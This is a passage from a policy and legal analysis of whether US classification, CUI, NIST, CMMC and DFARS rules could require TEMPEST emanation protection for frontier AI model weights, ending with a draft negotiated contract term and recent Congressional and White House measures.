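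DCSA's guidance on computer systems could also cover emanations, because the NISPOM requires it to draw on federal standards, including CNSS publications. A security plan for a classified system can therefore address emanations even though the regulation never mentions them. But the guidance concerns systems that process classified information, so it does not provide a route to TEMPEST review of systems that hold only unclassified commercial weights.

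Contractors have lost two protections they had under the 2006 manual. A contracting officer who wanted shielding at a US site needed a second agency to agree, and the customer paid for it. A developer taking on classified work today would be wise to negotiate both before signing. It may also find the paperwork confusing, because the instructions for DD Form 254 still cite the old manual, with a note that the department would update them as necessary once the regulation took effect.

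### Intelligence work

A developer that works for an intelligence agency is much more likely to deal with a CTTA. Section 117.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations adds requirements beyond the rest of the NISPOM for several especially sensitive kinds of information. One is sensitive compartmented information, which concerns or comes from intelligence sources and methods. The added requirements apply through the contract, and a company must accept them before it can negotiate a place in the program. It must also follow the intelligence community's own directives.

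The most important of these for a data center is Intelligence Community Directive 705, which requires agencies and contractors to handle sensitive compartmented information in an accredited SCIF. The directive's technical specifications assign a CTTA to review construction or renovation plans and recommend any countermeasures, so a TEMPEST review is part of accrediting the space. For ordinary Secret work, a review depends much more on the contracting activity raising the issue.

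The accredited space can be a single room or a whole data hall, and who is nearby also matters. If the developer in the example built a SCIF in one of its four halls, the foreign nationals nearby would include its own engineers in the next hall. The developer might have to move people, restrict access between buildings or build the SCIF elsewhere, but none of these steps would protect the weights those engineers work on.

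### Which copy of the weights would a review cover?

A commercial model could be used for classified work in several ways, and each brings a different copy of the weights and a different part of the campus under review.

| Arrangement | Copy under review | Space under review |
|---|---|---|
| Weights deployed in a classified enclave | The enclave's copy, because it sits on the same machines as classified prompts and answers | The enclave, wherever it is |
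| Weights fine-tuned on classified data | The fine-tuned version and its saved checkpoints | The machines that train, store and run that version |
| Classified and commercial work in one hall | Any copy on the classified machines | The classified section, plus nearby space and wiring that could carry its signals |

The simplest arrangement is to copy finished weights into an enclave so that an agency can use the model on secret documents. Microsoft announced a similar arrangement in May 2024, with GPT-4 running on a network isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. The company said the model could read files there but not learn from them. In such an enclave, a CTTA would examine whether the machines leak the agency's documents, and any shielding would also protect the weights on those machines.

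But the developer would keep an identical copy of the weights on its campus, and an eavesdropper who wanted them would target whichever copy was easier to reach. Reviewing the enclave would therefore do very little to keep the weights secret, though it would do a lot to protect the agency's secrets. The enclave also may not be at the developer's site. If an agency or a cleared cloud company runs it, and the developer's staff never need access to anything classified, the developer may not need a clearance.

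Fine-tuning on classified data changes the weights. Under the NISPOM, contractors who incorporate classified information into new material, or restate it in a new form, must mark the new material to match the source's classification. Whether a model "incorporates" its training data is debatable, since it may retain little of any one document, but a developer would struggle to prove that its model had memorized nothing. The contracting activity makes the final decision on classification under its contract, and it would probably treat the whole fine-tuned file as classified.

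The original weights would remain unclassified, but the developer would have to keep secrets out of its commercial models. If it trained its next commercial model on the classified model's answers, secrets could enter the commercial weights, and selling access to that model could disclose them. If this happened by accident, far more of the developer's campus would come under the NISPOM than it had planned.

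Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file, which is useless to a thief who lacks the original weights, so the agency has its own reason to care how well the developer protects the unclassified copy of those weights. It could ask for better protection in the contract, but the NISPOM would not require it.

TEMPEST review would reach furthest if the developer trained a frontier model on classified data from the start. If it used all four halls for the training, the entire campus would become a classified system, with cleared staff throughout and no ordinary commercial customers. That seems an unlikely choice for a company that earns most of its money from the public.

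In a shared hall, the developer could build a walled section for classified work and leave the commercial racks outside. A CTTA would treat those racks as part of the section's surroundings. The developer might have to reroute or filter some of the power cables, metal cooling pipes and network lines that serve both sides. This could slightly reduce leakage from the commercial racks, but only as a side effect, because shielding around the classified section would not cover them.

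Using the same machines for classified and commercial work would be harder still. The government would have to authorize the whole system for the classified data on it, and everyone with access to that data would need a clearance and a reason to see it. Commercial customers reach their models over the internet, which is difficult to allow on a system that holds classified data. Most developers would find it easier to buy separate machines.

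### The CoreWeave and Leidos project

A project announced in July 2026 follows the separate-facility approach. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to large AI labs, and Leidos, a government contractor, plan to run CoreWeave's AI platform inside SCIF-accredited data centers for US intelligence and defense agencies, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). Leidos would handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, and would adapt the platform to the agencies' missions. If the project goes ahead, Directive 705 would bring a CTTA into the planning of those facilities as a routine part of accreditation.

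The planned services include a classified cloud for training models as well as running them. This suggests that the companies expect agencies to train or fine-tune models on classified data, since a customer with only public data would have little reason to pay for a SCIF. The Next Web does not identify the models or the data. The plans are at an early stage. According to CoreWeave's filing, the arrangement depended on definitive agreements that the companies had not yet signed, and deployment depended on agencies' needs and federal funding.

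The project would not move most commercial AI, so the commercial data centers where CoreWeave serves AI labs would gain no TEMPEST review from it. CoreWeave passed one gigawatt of active power in the first quarter of 2026, ten times the capacity of the illustrative campus, and The Next Web expected the classified portion to be tiny by comparison. A working classified cloud could also make an agency less likely to ask a developer to build an enclave on its own campus, which would make the clearance route even less useful for protecting the developer's main copy of the weights.

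### What a clearance would demand of the developer

Citizenship would probably be the hardest requirement for a developer whose staff come from several countries. The main security officials must normally be US citizens, and so must almost everyone who sees classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a noncitizen limited access only in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. This exception never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. A permanent resident, however skilled, could keep training the commercial model but could not work on its Top Secret version.

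The developer could not clear every citizen on its staff in advance. Contractors must limit clearance requests to the minimum their classified work requires, and the NISPOM forbids building a reserve of cleared employees. A small contract would therefore leave most of the people who work with commercial weights without government vetting.

The FOCI measures depend on how much power the foreign investors have. For minority investors who cannot elect a director, it may be enough for the board to pass a resolution that identifies the foreign shareholders and certifies that the company can keep them away from classified information. If a minority investor is entitled to a board seat, DCSA may require a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared outside director on the board and creates a permanent security committee. A foreign investor who effectively controls the company would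 face stricter measures, up to handing its voting rights to government-approved US citizens.

DCSA can also look beyond ownership and ask a company to change loan agreements, reduce its foreign income or separate the part of the business that does classified work. A developer with foreign lenders or large customers abroad might find these requests more costly than adding a director. It would also have to report changes of ownership and begin talking to DCSA when negotiations might lead to foreign control. Frontier developers raise money often, so they would have to do this repeatedly.

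A developer that processes classified data on its campus must appoint a security manager for the systems involved, in addition to the officials who must hold clearances. One employee may hold several of these positions if the operation is small. The developer must also run an insider threat program, train cleared staff every year, report suspicious contacts and inspect itself at least annually. A senior manager then certifies the results to the government.

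Some of this could help protect the commercial weights. An insider threat program might notice an employee copying files for a foreign buyer, and cleared managers could receive classified reports about the methods foreign intelligence services use. These benefits matter for a developer that RAND would place at a low security level. But they don't depend on a TEMPEST review, and the developer could get many of them for less money by improving its own security.

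The timetable is uncertain because the NISPOM sets no deadline for DCSA to decide. DCSA may, at its discretion, grant an interim clearance while investigations continue. Employees can receive temporary access, usually for up to a year, unless they are noncitizens. If a company does not get its clearance in time for a subcontract, DCSA can keep processing it for future work, provided that the company did not cause the delay and another classified opportunity is likely within 12 months. A clearance lasts only as long as the company needs access, so a developer could spend months qualifying for one contract and lose its clearance when the work ends.

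### Classified threat information without a facility clearance

A developer that mainly wants to know whether anyone is trying to collect its emanations has a less demanding option. Section 117.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers a Department of Homeland Security program that shares classified information with companies in critical infrastructure, the industries the country depends on most. The program is meant to improve the exchange of cybersecurity information. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides who may take part and can approve security clearances for individual employees.

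Homeland Security supervises the arrangement and takes on duties similar to a facility security officer's, which spares participants some of the work of a full clearance. But approval under the program is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies do not have to accept it as one. A participating developer could not use the approval to win classified contracts or store classified material under the normal NISPOM rules.

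The government has long treated information technology as critical infrastructure, so a frontier developer could plausibly qualify. A few of its security staff might then learn whether a foreign service has collected emanations from data centers, and from what distance. This would help the developer decide whether to pay for shielding, even if the details had to remain secret. But a briefing would not include an inspection. A developer convinced by the briefing that its campus was exposed would still need someone to measure the halls, and the program gives it no right to a CTTA.

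## Could model weights be controlled unclassified information?

Weights that a developer trains at its own expense and for its own use are not controlled unclassified information (CUI), however sensitive they are. Weights that a developer fine-tunes for an agency may be CUI, but the standard rules for protecting CUI do not cover emanations. An agency that wants protection against emanations has to negotiate for it.

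The CUI program is still relevant because it is the government's main system for protecting unclassified information in private hands. A company can take on CUI duties without a facility clearance because the NISPOM leaves CUI requirements to each contract.

### What counts as CUI

Agencies used to protect unclassified information under their own labels and rules, which made it hard to share. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set common rules for the whole executive branch. These rules are in title 32, part 2002 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) has the current text.

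Information must meet two conditions to be CUI. First, the government, or someone acting "for or on behalf of the Government", must have created it or possess it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to safeguard it or limit who receives it. Part 2002 excludes classified information, as well as information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and that was not created or possessed by or for an agency. The Government Contractor (2024), a legal publication, suggests learning what CUI is not, because the definition is so broad.

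The legal authority for controlling the information must be specific. A statute that exempts a type of record from public disclosure is enough, but an agency head's general power to assess risks is not. Agencies may use only the categories that the National Archives has approved and listed in its public CUI Registry. An official who thinks a company's weights are dangerous therefore cannot label them CUI for that reason alone. Under Part 2002, applying the label to information that does not qualify for it is misuse.

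CUI is called CUI Specified if the underlying law or policy spells out particular protections. Otherwise, it is CUI Basic, and agencies use a uniform set of controls.

### Weights the developer trains for itself

The exclusion closely fits the illustrative campus because the developer created the weights for its own business and keeps them in its own systems. Training on public government web pages would not change this, because a page that an agency has published for the public is not CUI.

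The government's own copy of the weights would probably be CUI. If a developer gives an agency a model to test under Executive Order 14409, the agency possesses the weights, so its copy meets the first condition. The copy probably meets the second too, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The agency would then have to protect its copy as CUI, and so would a contractor that received the copy to run tests. But the developer's original would stay outside the CUI program because it did not come from the agency.

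### Weights fine-tuned for an agency

If an agency pays the developer to fine-tune a model on case files that are CUI, the developer creates the new weights for the government, so the exclusion should no longer apply. The developer could argue that it still applies, because part 2002 excludes information that "did not come from, or was not created or possessed by or for," an agency, and the new weights did not come from one. But reading the "or" that literally would exclude nearly everything contractors produce for the government, which contradicts the first half of the definition.

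Whether the weights meet the second condition depends on what they contain. Part 2002 covers "incorporating, restating, or paraphrasing" CUI in a new document, and its definition of a document is broad enough to include electronic data from which someone can obtain information. As with classified training data, the agency's case is strongest if the model has memorized the files.

The agency would probably win a dispute over a borderline case, at least at first. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes some agencies as "aggressive in their designations". Contractors can ask for a correction, but agencies expect them to follow the marking if the request fails. Part 2002 requires each agency to have a process for challenges.

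Fine-tuning on public material would also produce weights for the government, but the agency would need to find a Registry category that fits them. One category covers vulnerabilities in information systems, which might include a model trained to find flaws in an agency's own network. In each of these situations, the original commercial weights remain private, even though the fine-tuned weights may be almost identical.

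### Commercial weights that process an agency's CUI

An agency's employees could also paste CUI into a commercial model running on the campus. Their prompts and the model's answers could be CUI, but the weights would not be, because answering a question does not change them.

The machines would still have to meet CUI rules, and which rules apply depends on the service. If the developer runs the model for the agency, doing information processing that the government might otherwise do itself, Part 2002 treats the system as a federal information system, even if private customers share it. The agency may then hold it to the same requirements as its own systems. If the developer receives a few CUI documents while writing software for the agency, and uses its model to read them, the system remains nonfederal, and the agency has much less control over how the developer protects the system.

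This distinction also supports the narrow reading of "national security system", because the two definitions use nearly the same words about contractors and other organizations acting on behalf of an agency. Under part 2002, a contractor's system is not federal merely because the contractor has received government information.

Under the CUI rules, an agency has its best chance of requiring emanation protection when the developer runs the model for it as a service. If the agency required such protection for comparable systems of its own, it could require the same for the machines that run the model for its employees. The requirement would not cover machines that only train the developer's next model.

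### Export-controlled weights

A company that holds export-controlled technology does not necessarily hold CUI. The CUI Registry includes a category for export-controlled information, but that category satisfies only the condition about legal authority. The information must also be part of the government's work in some way, and weights that a developer trained for itself are not.

If the developer applied for an export license and described its model in the application, the government's copy of the application could be CUI, but the developer's own files would not become CUI. Export rules can restrict who receives privately held weights without making the weights CUI.

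### What the CUI standards require

Section 2002.14 sets out the basic precautions for weights that do qualify. Holders must keep CUI in a controlled environment and take reasonable steps to stop unauthorized people from seeing it or overhearing discussions of it. Outside that environment, they must keep it under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier.

The general duty to take precautions is a weak basis for requiring shielding, an expensive measure that NIST's technical standards omit. An official might argue that the duty covers shielding because someone who reads data from a GPU's radio signals is observing CUI, and that is a fair reading of the words in isolation. But part 2002 directs agencies to NIST's standards for computer systems and bars them from imposing stricter controls on CUI Basic outside the agency except by agreement.

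Federal information systems follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are standard selections from the catalog based on how much harm a breach would do. CUI Basic needs at least moderate protection for confidentiality.

A contractor's own systems follow a shorter document, SP 800-171. The current revision, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), is based on the moderate baseline but omits controls that are mainly the government's responsibility, are not directly related to confidentiality or duplicate other controls. Its 17 families of requirements cover areas such as login security, encryption, staff screening and physical access.

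SP 800-171 (Ross and Pillitteri) applies only to equipment that handles CUI or protects equipment that does. A company can narrow the scope further by isolating that equipment, physically or through network controls. The illustrative developer could therefore put an agency's work on a separate group of machines in one hall and leave the rest of the campus unchanged.

NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for CUI connected to a critical program or a high value asset. It addresses well-resourced attackers who may combine hacking, physical access and deception, so a requirement on emanations would naturally belong there. NIST released the final version of the third revision on May 13, 2026. According to the Wiley alert, the revision adds 80 controls, withdraws 12 and significantly changes 12.

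The final public draft of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) lists only two physical requirements, and neither covers emanations. One concerns intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, and the other concerns the delivery and removal of system components. NIST's summary of the main changes in the final version (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) does not mention emanations, so the final version probably leaves them out too. Agencies also choose which requirements to use, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select them all.

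### The control that does cover emanations

SP 800-53 has a control for emanations, PE-19, "Information Leakage". Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage* reproduces the control's one-sentence requirement to protect the system from leaks through electromagnetic signals. The requirement does not mention sound, which TEMPEST also covers. Agencies choose protections based on the system's security category or classification, their own policies and the risk they will accept, so PE-19 can apply to unclassified systems.

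An optional addition, PE-19(1), requires protection that follows national emissions security policies, which include the former TEMPEST policies (CSF Tools, *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures*).

Neither PE-19 nor PE-19(1) is in a standard baseline. CSF Tools marks PE-19(1) as "not part of any baseline", and UpGuard's *PE-19*, a security company's guide, gives PE-19 the same status. SP 800-171 has no equivalent because Ross and Pillitteri started from the moderate baseline, so they never had to decide whether to keep PE-19. Civilian agencies may rarely deal with it either. GSA's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* (2025), a guide from the agency that manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, stops at PE-18.

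| Standard | Where it applies | Does it require PE-19 or PE-19(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 baselines | Federal information systems, including those a contractor runs for an agency | No, at any of the three levels |
| SP 800-171, revision 3 | CUI on a contractor's own systems | No |
| SP 800-172, revision 3 | CUI connected to critical programs or high value assets, if the agency selects it | Not in the 2025 draft, and probably not in the final version |
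| CMMC Levels 1 to 3 | Defense contractors' own systems | No |

Adding PE-19(1) to a contract could achieve less than an agency expects. The control ties protection to national policy and to the information's category or classification, and the public TEMPEST rules do not call for reviews of unclassified systems inside the United States, so a developer could argue that it complied by doing nothing. PE-19 itself requires a result but does not specify who checks it, so a developer might rely on its own consultant. An agency that wants a CTTA to visit would need to write that into the agreement.

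Still, agencies can start from PE-19's accepted wording. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed tailoring NIST's catalog to AI training clusters, and a tailored set of controls could include PE-19.

### Agreeing on stricter protection

Section 2002.14 lets an agency and a contractor agree to raise the confidentiality level of CUI Basic above moderate, but the agency cannot impose the higher level just by sending the information with stricter instructions. Agreements include contracts, grants, licenses and memoranda of understanding, so the agency does not have to be buying anything.

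Raising the level to high would not be enough because the high baseline also omits PE-19, so the agreement would have to name the control. A developer might object that part 2002 lets the parties choose a higher level but does not expressly let them add controls from outside the baselines. The agency has the better argument, since NIST designed the baselines as starting points and part 2002 recognizes that agencies tailor controls to risk. The objection would also be harder to make for a developer that had already signed the agreement.

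An agency could require emanation protection indirectly, by writing it into one of the blanks that SP 800-171 leaves for agencies to fill in, such as the one for the engineering principles a contractor must follow. This would invite a dispute over whether the agency was using the blank to add a control that NIST had left out, so naming PE-19 openly would be safer for both the agency and the contractor.

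Any such agreement has to involve CUI. An agency could use one to protect a fine-tuned model or the machines that process the agency's documents, but part 2002 would give the agency no basis for applying the same terms to unrelated commercial weights.

### CMMC and its costs

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet the security requirements in their contracts. Level 1 requires basic protection for nonpublic contract information. Level 2 covers CUI and uses the 110 requirements in revision 2 of SP 800-171, although NIST has since issued revision 3. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an accredited private assessor.

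To reach Level 3, a contractor must first obtain Level 2 certification and then meet 24 controls from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172, according to the Wiley alert. None of the 24 concerns physical protection. Government assessors conduct the Level 3 assessment, which makes it the part of CMMC most like a TEMPEST review. But they check the contractor against a fixed list, and a contractor would not fail for having an unshielded data hall.

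The new revision of SP 800-172 will become part of CMMC only after further rulemaking. Agencies can already put the revision's controls into individual contracts, as the Wiley alert points out.

The department is phasing CMMC in over three years. The program rule took effect in December 2024, and the rule that puts CMMC into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025. Mondaq's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance May Impact Government Contractors* reported the first solicitations with CMMC requirements. In the current phase, the department mainly asks for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Under the published schedule, independent Level 2 certification becomes a regular requirement on November 10, 2026, Level 3 follows a year later, and CMMC will be in all applicable contracts in November 2028.

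In its 2024 program rule, the department estimated that a Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over a three-year cycle. These estimates cover the assessment and annual confirmations of compliance, but not the cost of meeting the requirements, because the department assumed that contractors had already met them under earlier contracts.

Level 3 costs far more. The department estimated that a larger company would spend $21.1 million on initial engineering work and $4.1 million a year after that. For a small company, it estimated $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year. Neither estimate includes shielding, so a developer that chose CMMC to address emanations could spend more than $20 million without any protection against them.

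Civilian agencies do not use CMMC. In January 2025 the officials who write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common purchasing rules, proposed a CUI rule for contractors across the government. It would introduce a standard form identifying the CUI involved in each contract and apply SP 800-171 to contractors' own systems. The proposal was not final by the end of 2025. A similar final rule would extend CUI duties to more developers, but it would not add a duty to control emanations because it would rely on SP 800-171.

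### Would a category for model weights help?

The government could create a new CUI category for model weights. Agencies now have to fit weights into categories meant for other things, such as trade secrets, so two agencies might handle the same model differently. With a dedicated category, every agency and contractor would know that weights need protection. The category could also cover fine-tuned models that contain no secrets from their training data but would still be dangerous if misused.

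The National Archives could create a category for model weights only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy specifically required or permitted agencies to control them. The President could probably provide that authority without Congress by directing agencies to protect the weights they hold. An agency's senior CUI official would then submit the new authority to the National Archives, which could approve a category and add it to the CUI Registry.

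Labeling weights CUI Basic would not address emanations, because the standard controls for CUI Basic omit PE-19, the control that covers them. But a presidential policy could require a TEMPEST assessment for certain weights, which would make them CUI Specified. Agencies would then have to require the assessment when they shared the weights with contractors. This would better protect models that agencies commission or receive for testing, although the developer's own copy would remain the easier target.

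The objection that a category would not cover private weights is much harder to answer. Categories apply to information that already has a connection to the government, and the developer's own weights have none. The National Archives could try to amend part 2002 to remove the exclusion for private information, but the rule binds private organizations only through agreements. A developer without such an agreement would still have no duty to let a CTTA into its data center.

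## Can a government contract require emanation protection?

A government contract can require protection against emanations even if all the data involved are unclassified. The Defense Department has a standard clause whose wording is not limited to classified work. But the clause covers equipment that a contractor supplies to the department or uses on its behalf, so it would normally not apply to the data halls where a developer trains commercial models. The government would have to negotiate a broader term to protect those halls, and frontier developers could refuse because so little of their income comes from the government.

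### The Defense Department's clause

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) contains the department's purchasing rules. Under the DFARS's *239.7102-2 Compromising emanations*, the office that needs the equipment, known as the requiring activity, decides how to protect it. That office gives the contracting officer four things:

- the TEMPEST standard or other standard that applies
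- the markings that certified equipment must carry
- the inspection requirements for checking compliance
- the date until which the equipment's accreditation counts as current

The contracting officer then adds the DFARS clause *252.239-7000 Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019). The clause requires the contractor to "provide or use only information technology, as specified by the Government" that is accredited under the chosen standard. The default is NSTISSAM TEMPEST 1-92, which sets out laboratory tests for equipment, but the contract can name another.

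If the contracting officer asks, the contractor must supply documents supporting the accreditation. Even if the accreditation is valid, the government may also run its own tests on delivered equipment at the installation site or the contractor's facility. For a year after installation, the contractor must correct or replace deficient equipment at no cost to the government, unless the contract's warranty terms differ.

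This guarantee covers equipment and is not a TEMPEST review. The clause does not mention a CTTA, and a laboratory test of a server does not account for the distance to the fence or the people in the next building.

The clause also fits AI hardware poorly. A 100-megawatt campus could hold tens of thousands of accelerators, which manufacturers design for speed, and the developer might replace them every few years. Shielding a hall would probably be easier than accrediting every type of server in it. But a shielded hall is not information technology, so the contract would have to name a standard that accepts shielding around the equipment as a substitute.

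### What the acquisition overhaul changed

In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the government's purchasing rules. The defense part of this work has two phases, according to the Wiley alert *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). In the first, effective February 1, 2026, the Defense Department issues class deviations, which tell contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation. In the second, it takes public comments and makes the new rules permanent.

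The emanations rule is now in section 240.373-3, which comes from the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*. (The administration has used "Department of War" as a name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* emptied the subpart that used to contain the rule. The clause number has not changed.

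Looking up the rule can be confusing because the instruction to use the clause still appears under its old section number in the May 2026 edition of the DFARS (*239.7103 Contract clauses*, 2026), although contracting officers now follow the deviation.

Under the new section, the requiring activity must tell the contracting officer "for all acquisitions" whether the information technology needs protection against emanations. Most purchases presumably won't need it, but the requirement gives officials a routine occasion to raise the subject when they buy AI services.

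The Department of War kept the emanations text when it revised the deviation in June 2026. It revised the deviation again in July, and the covering memo lists no change to the emanations text. The July revision suspended the CMMC phase planned for November 2026, so independent certification will not become a regular requirement that month. Contractors that handle covered defense information must still comply with SP 800-171.

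The second phase of the overhaul could matter more for AI. When the department proposes its permanent rule, commenters could ask it to add a facility review to the clause or to name model weights as something that may need protection.

### Can the clause apply to unclassified data?

Under section 240.373-3, the contracting officer inserts the clause whenever the information technology requires protection against emanations, and the requiring activity decides whether it does. The section does not require the data to be classified. The Department of War states that its rules for protecting unclassified defense information do not displace other physical security requirements. A contract can therefore require a contractor both to follow SP 800-171 and to control emanations.

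The requiring activity would still have to justify the requirement, because procurement law allows restrictive requirements only as far as the agency's needs justify them. A company that could not meet the requirement might file a protest. The department would have to explain why an unclassified system in the United States needs protection that the public TEMPEST rules don't normally require. This would be easier to explain for a model fine-tuned to find flaws in military networks than for one that helps office staff write emails.

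Commercial purchasing rules create another difficulty. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* tells contracting officers to treat a business unit's services as commercial if the unit is a nontraditional defense contractor, uses the same pool of employees as it does for commercial customers, and prices the services similarly. Many AI services would probably qualify. The department also generally requires officials to buy cloud services on commercial terms if those terms are consistent with federal law and the agency's needs.

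Several clauses near the emanations clause in the DFARS expressly apply to commercial purchases, but the instruction for the emanations clause does not mention commercial purchases. A developer could argue that the department therefore cannot add the clause to a standard commercial subscription. The department could reply that the instruction covers all contracts for information technology that needs the protection. It would have a stronger position if it also wrote the requirement into its description of what it was buying.

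In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending its security reviews for foreign ownership, control or influence from classified work to unclassified contracts and subcontracts above $5 million. The proposal implements a provision of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts* (2026). The emanations clause can already cover unclassified contracts, but a general requirement for facility reviews would be easier to defend if Congress had asked for it.

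### Why the clause would miss the training halls

Suppose the department buys access to a model that the illustrative developer runs in Hall 1, while the developer trains its next commercial model in the other three halls. The clause could cover the machines in Hall 1 because the developer uses them for the department, but the machines in the other halls do no work under the contract.

The words "as specified by the Government" describe information technology that the contractor provides or uses under the contract, not the whole campus, though an official might try to read them that broadly. The statutory definition of information technology, which the Department of War repeats in its supply-chain rules, supports the narrower reading. The definition includes a contractor's equipment if the contract requires its use, or requires its use to a significant extent in performing a service. It excludes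 equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract.

The result would be different if the department paid for a training run. The developer would then be using the training machines to perform the contract, and the clause could apply to them. The argument for applying the clause would be much weaker if the developer had finished training the model before it signed the contract.

The contractor must use accredited equipment, but the government has the right to test only equipment "delivered under this contract". A developer that sells access to a model over the internet delivers a service and keeps the machines, so the right to test would not cover them.

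| What the department buys | Equipment the duty could cover | Does the right to test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for a military base | The servers | Yes |
| Access to a model that runs in Hall 1 | The machines that run it | Doubtful, because the developer keeps them |
| A new model that the developer trains to order in Hall 2 | The machines used for that training | Doubtful, for the same reason |
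| Nothing that involves Halls 3 and 4 | None | No |

Cloud purchasing rules would not cover a developer's general commercial weights. The Department of War expects cloud contracts to include suitable terms for inspections and audits, but it links those terms to government data and government-related data. The second category covers material that a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. It excludes software code and algorithms that are not uniquely applied to government data. Weights fine-tuned on an agency's files might qualify as government-related data.

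### Negotiating a broader term

A contracting officer can write a special clause requiring emanation protection for a particular contract, but the agency would need to show that the clause serves the contract's purpose. It could argue that a thief might study any stolen copy of the weights to find weaknesses in the model the agency relies on. That argument covers every copy of that model, but not an unrelated model the agency will never use.

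An other transaction agreement would give both sides more freedom, because most ordinary purchasing rules do not apply to it. Congress lets the department use these agreements for research and prototypes. Frontier developers already know the format. In July 2025 the department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement of this type.

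The agreement still needs a suitable project, and a prototype project must be directly relevant to the department's missions or to systems it uses or plans to acquire. Simply securing a commercial building would be hard to present as a prototype. But the department could pay to develop and test methods of measuring emanations from a large AI cluster, with the developer's campus as the test site. The training halls would then be part of the work, which avoids the main limit of the standard clause. The project would also produce measurements from a working data center, which public research lacks.

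### A possible term for the illustrative campus

A negotiated term for the campus could contain these elements. The deadlines are only examples.

| Element | Outline of the term |
|---|---|
| Scope | All four halls, while they hold the weights of a model the agency uses or of that model's planned successor |
| Timing | One review within 90 days of signing, and another before major changes to walls, power or cooling |
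| Access | A CTTA and a small named team may inspect the halls, trace cables and measure signals under escort; they may not log in to the developer's systems |
| Confidentiality | The team may use its recordings only for the review and must delete them afterward; the agency protects the developer's trade secrets |
| Standard | The CTTA applies the usual factors for government facilities and treats the weights as though they were Secret |
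| Findings | The developer receives an unclassified list of recommended countermeasures and their estimated costs |
| Remedy | The developer installs the countermeasures up to an agreed cost; above that, the government pays or the parties negotiate |
| Refusal | The agency may end the contract or move its work elsewhere |

The standard is the most important part of this draft. A term that only cited national TEMPEST policy would have the same weakness as PE-19(1), because the developer might comply by doing nothing. Treating the weights as Secret for the review gives the CTTA a sensitivity level to assess against, without classifying the weights or requiring any staff to hold a clearance. The term should also commit the agency to a review wherever the campus is.

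The developer needs an unclassified list because its staff might not be allowed to read the CTTA's reasons. They would then have to decide whether to pay for a filter without knowing which foreign service it was meant to stop. A security clearance for one or two employees would help, but the contract term can work without one.

Ending the contract is a weak remedy against a developer that does not need the money. Damages for a stolen model would be a stronger remedy in theory, but the agency would struggle to prove that the thief had used emanations. A rule for sharing the cost of countermeasures is more useful, because a disagreement over them is most likely to be about who pays.

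The developer is a tenant, so it can promise only what its lease allows. If the landlord controls the outer walls, the electrical rooms or the land inside the fence, the agency also needs the landlord's written consent. If the agency has no CTTA available to send, it would have to arrange for another agency's CTTA before signing the contract.

### What Congress and the White House have asked for

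Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks including the theft of AI systems, and take account of attackers as capable as the intelligence services of rival powers. It is supposed to build on existing standards such as NIST's and on CMMC. The section provides for the department to put the requirements into contracts through the DFARS.

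Section 1513 could reach further than the emanations clause. It concerns AI that the department acquires, including the model's weights, and companies that develop, store or host that AI under an agreement with the department. If the department acquires a model trained on the illustrative campus, officials could argue that the framework should protect the copy there too. The developer could reply that Congress meant only the copy the department uses. Officials would have the better argument if the framework treated theft of the weights as a risk to the department, because a thief can use any copy.

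Section 1513 does not single out emanations. SP 800-171 and CMMC do not address them either, so a framework built on either one would not cover them unless the Department of War added a control such as PE-19, or a facility review for the most capable models. As of the June 2026 revision, the DFARS part on information security had no section specific to AI. The fiscal 2027 defense authorization act would be a natural place for Congress to require emanation protection in the framework, and recent annual acts have become law in December.

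*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, asks for something closer to a TEMPEST standard. It recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST lead work on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These facilities should be able to resist the most determined and capable state attackers, a requirement close to RAND's definition of SL5.

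However, this recommendation concerns data centers for military and intelligence use. The White House justified it by citing the sensitivity of the government data that AI systems would process there. The plan separately recommends working with developers to protect private AI innovations, but it does not propose requiring those developers to follow the high-security standards.

The gap in emanations controls that the Foundation for American Innovation found was still open seven months after the plan. NIST had proposed overlays for AI systems in August 2025. An overlay tailors NIST's SP 800-53 catalog to a particular use, so NIST could include PE-19 in one. An agency could then cite the overlay in a contract instead of writing its own wording. A standard for high-security data centers would be even more useful if the agencies publish enough of it for an uncleared developer to follow.

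### Bargains over land, permits and funding

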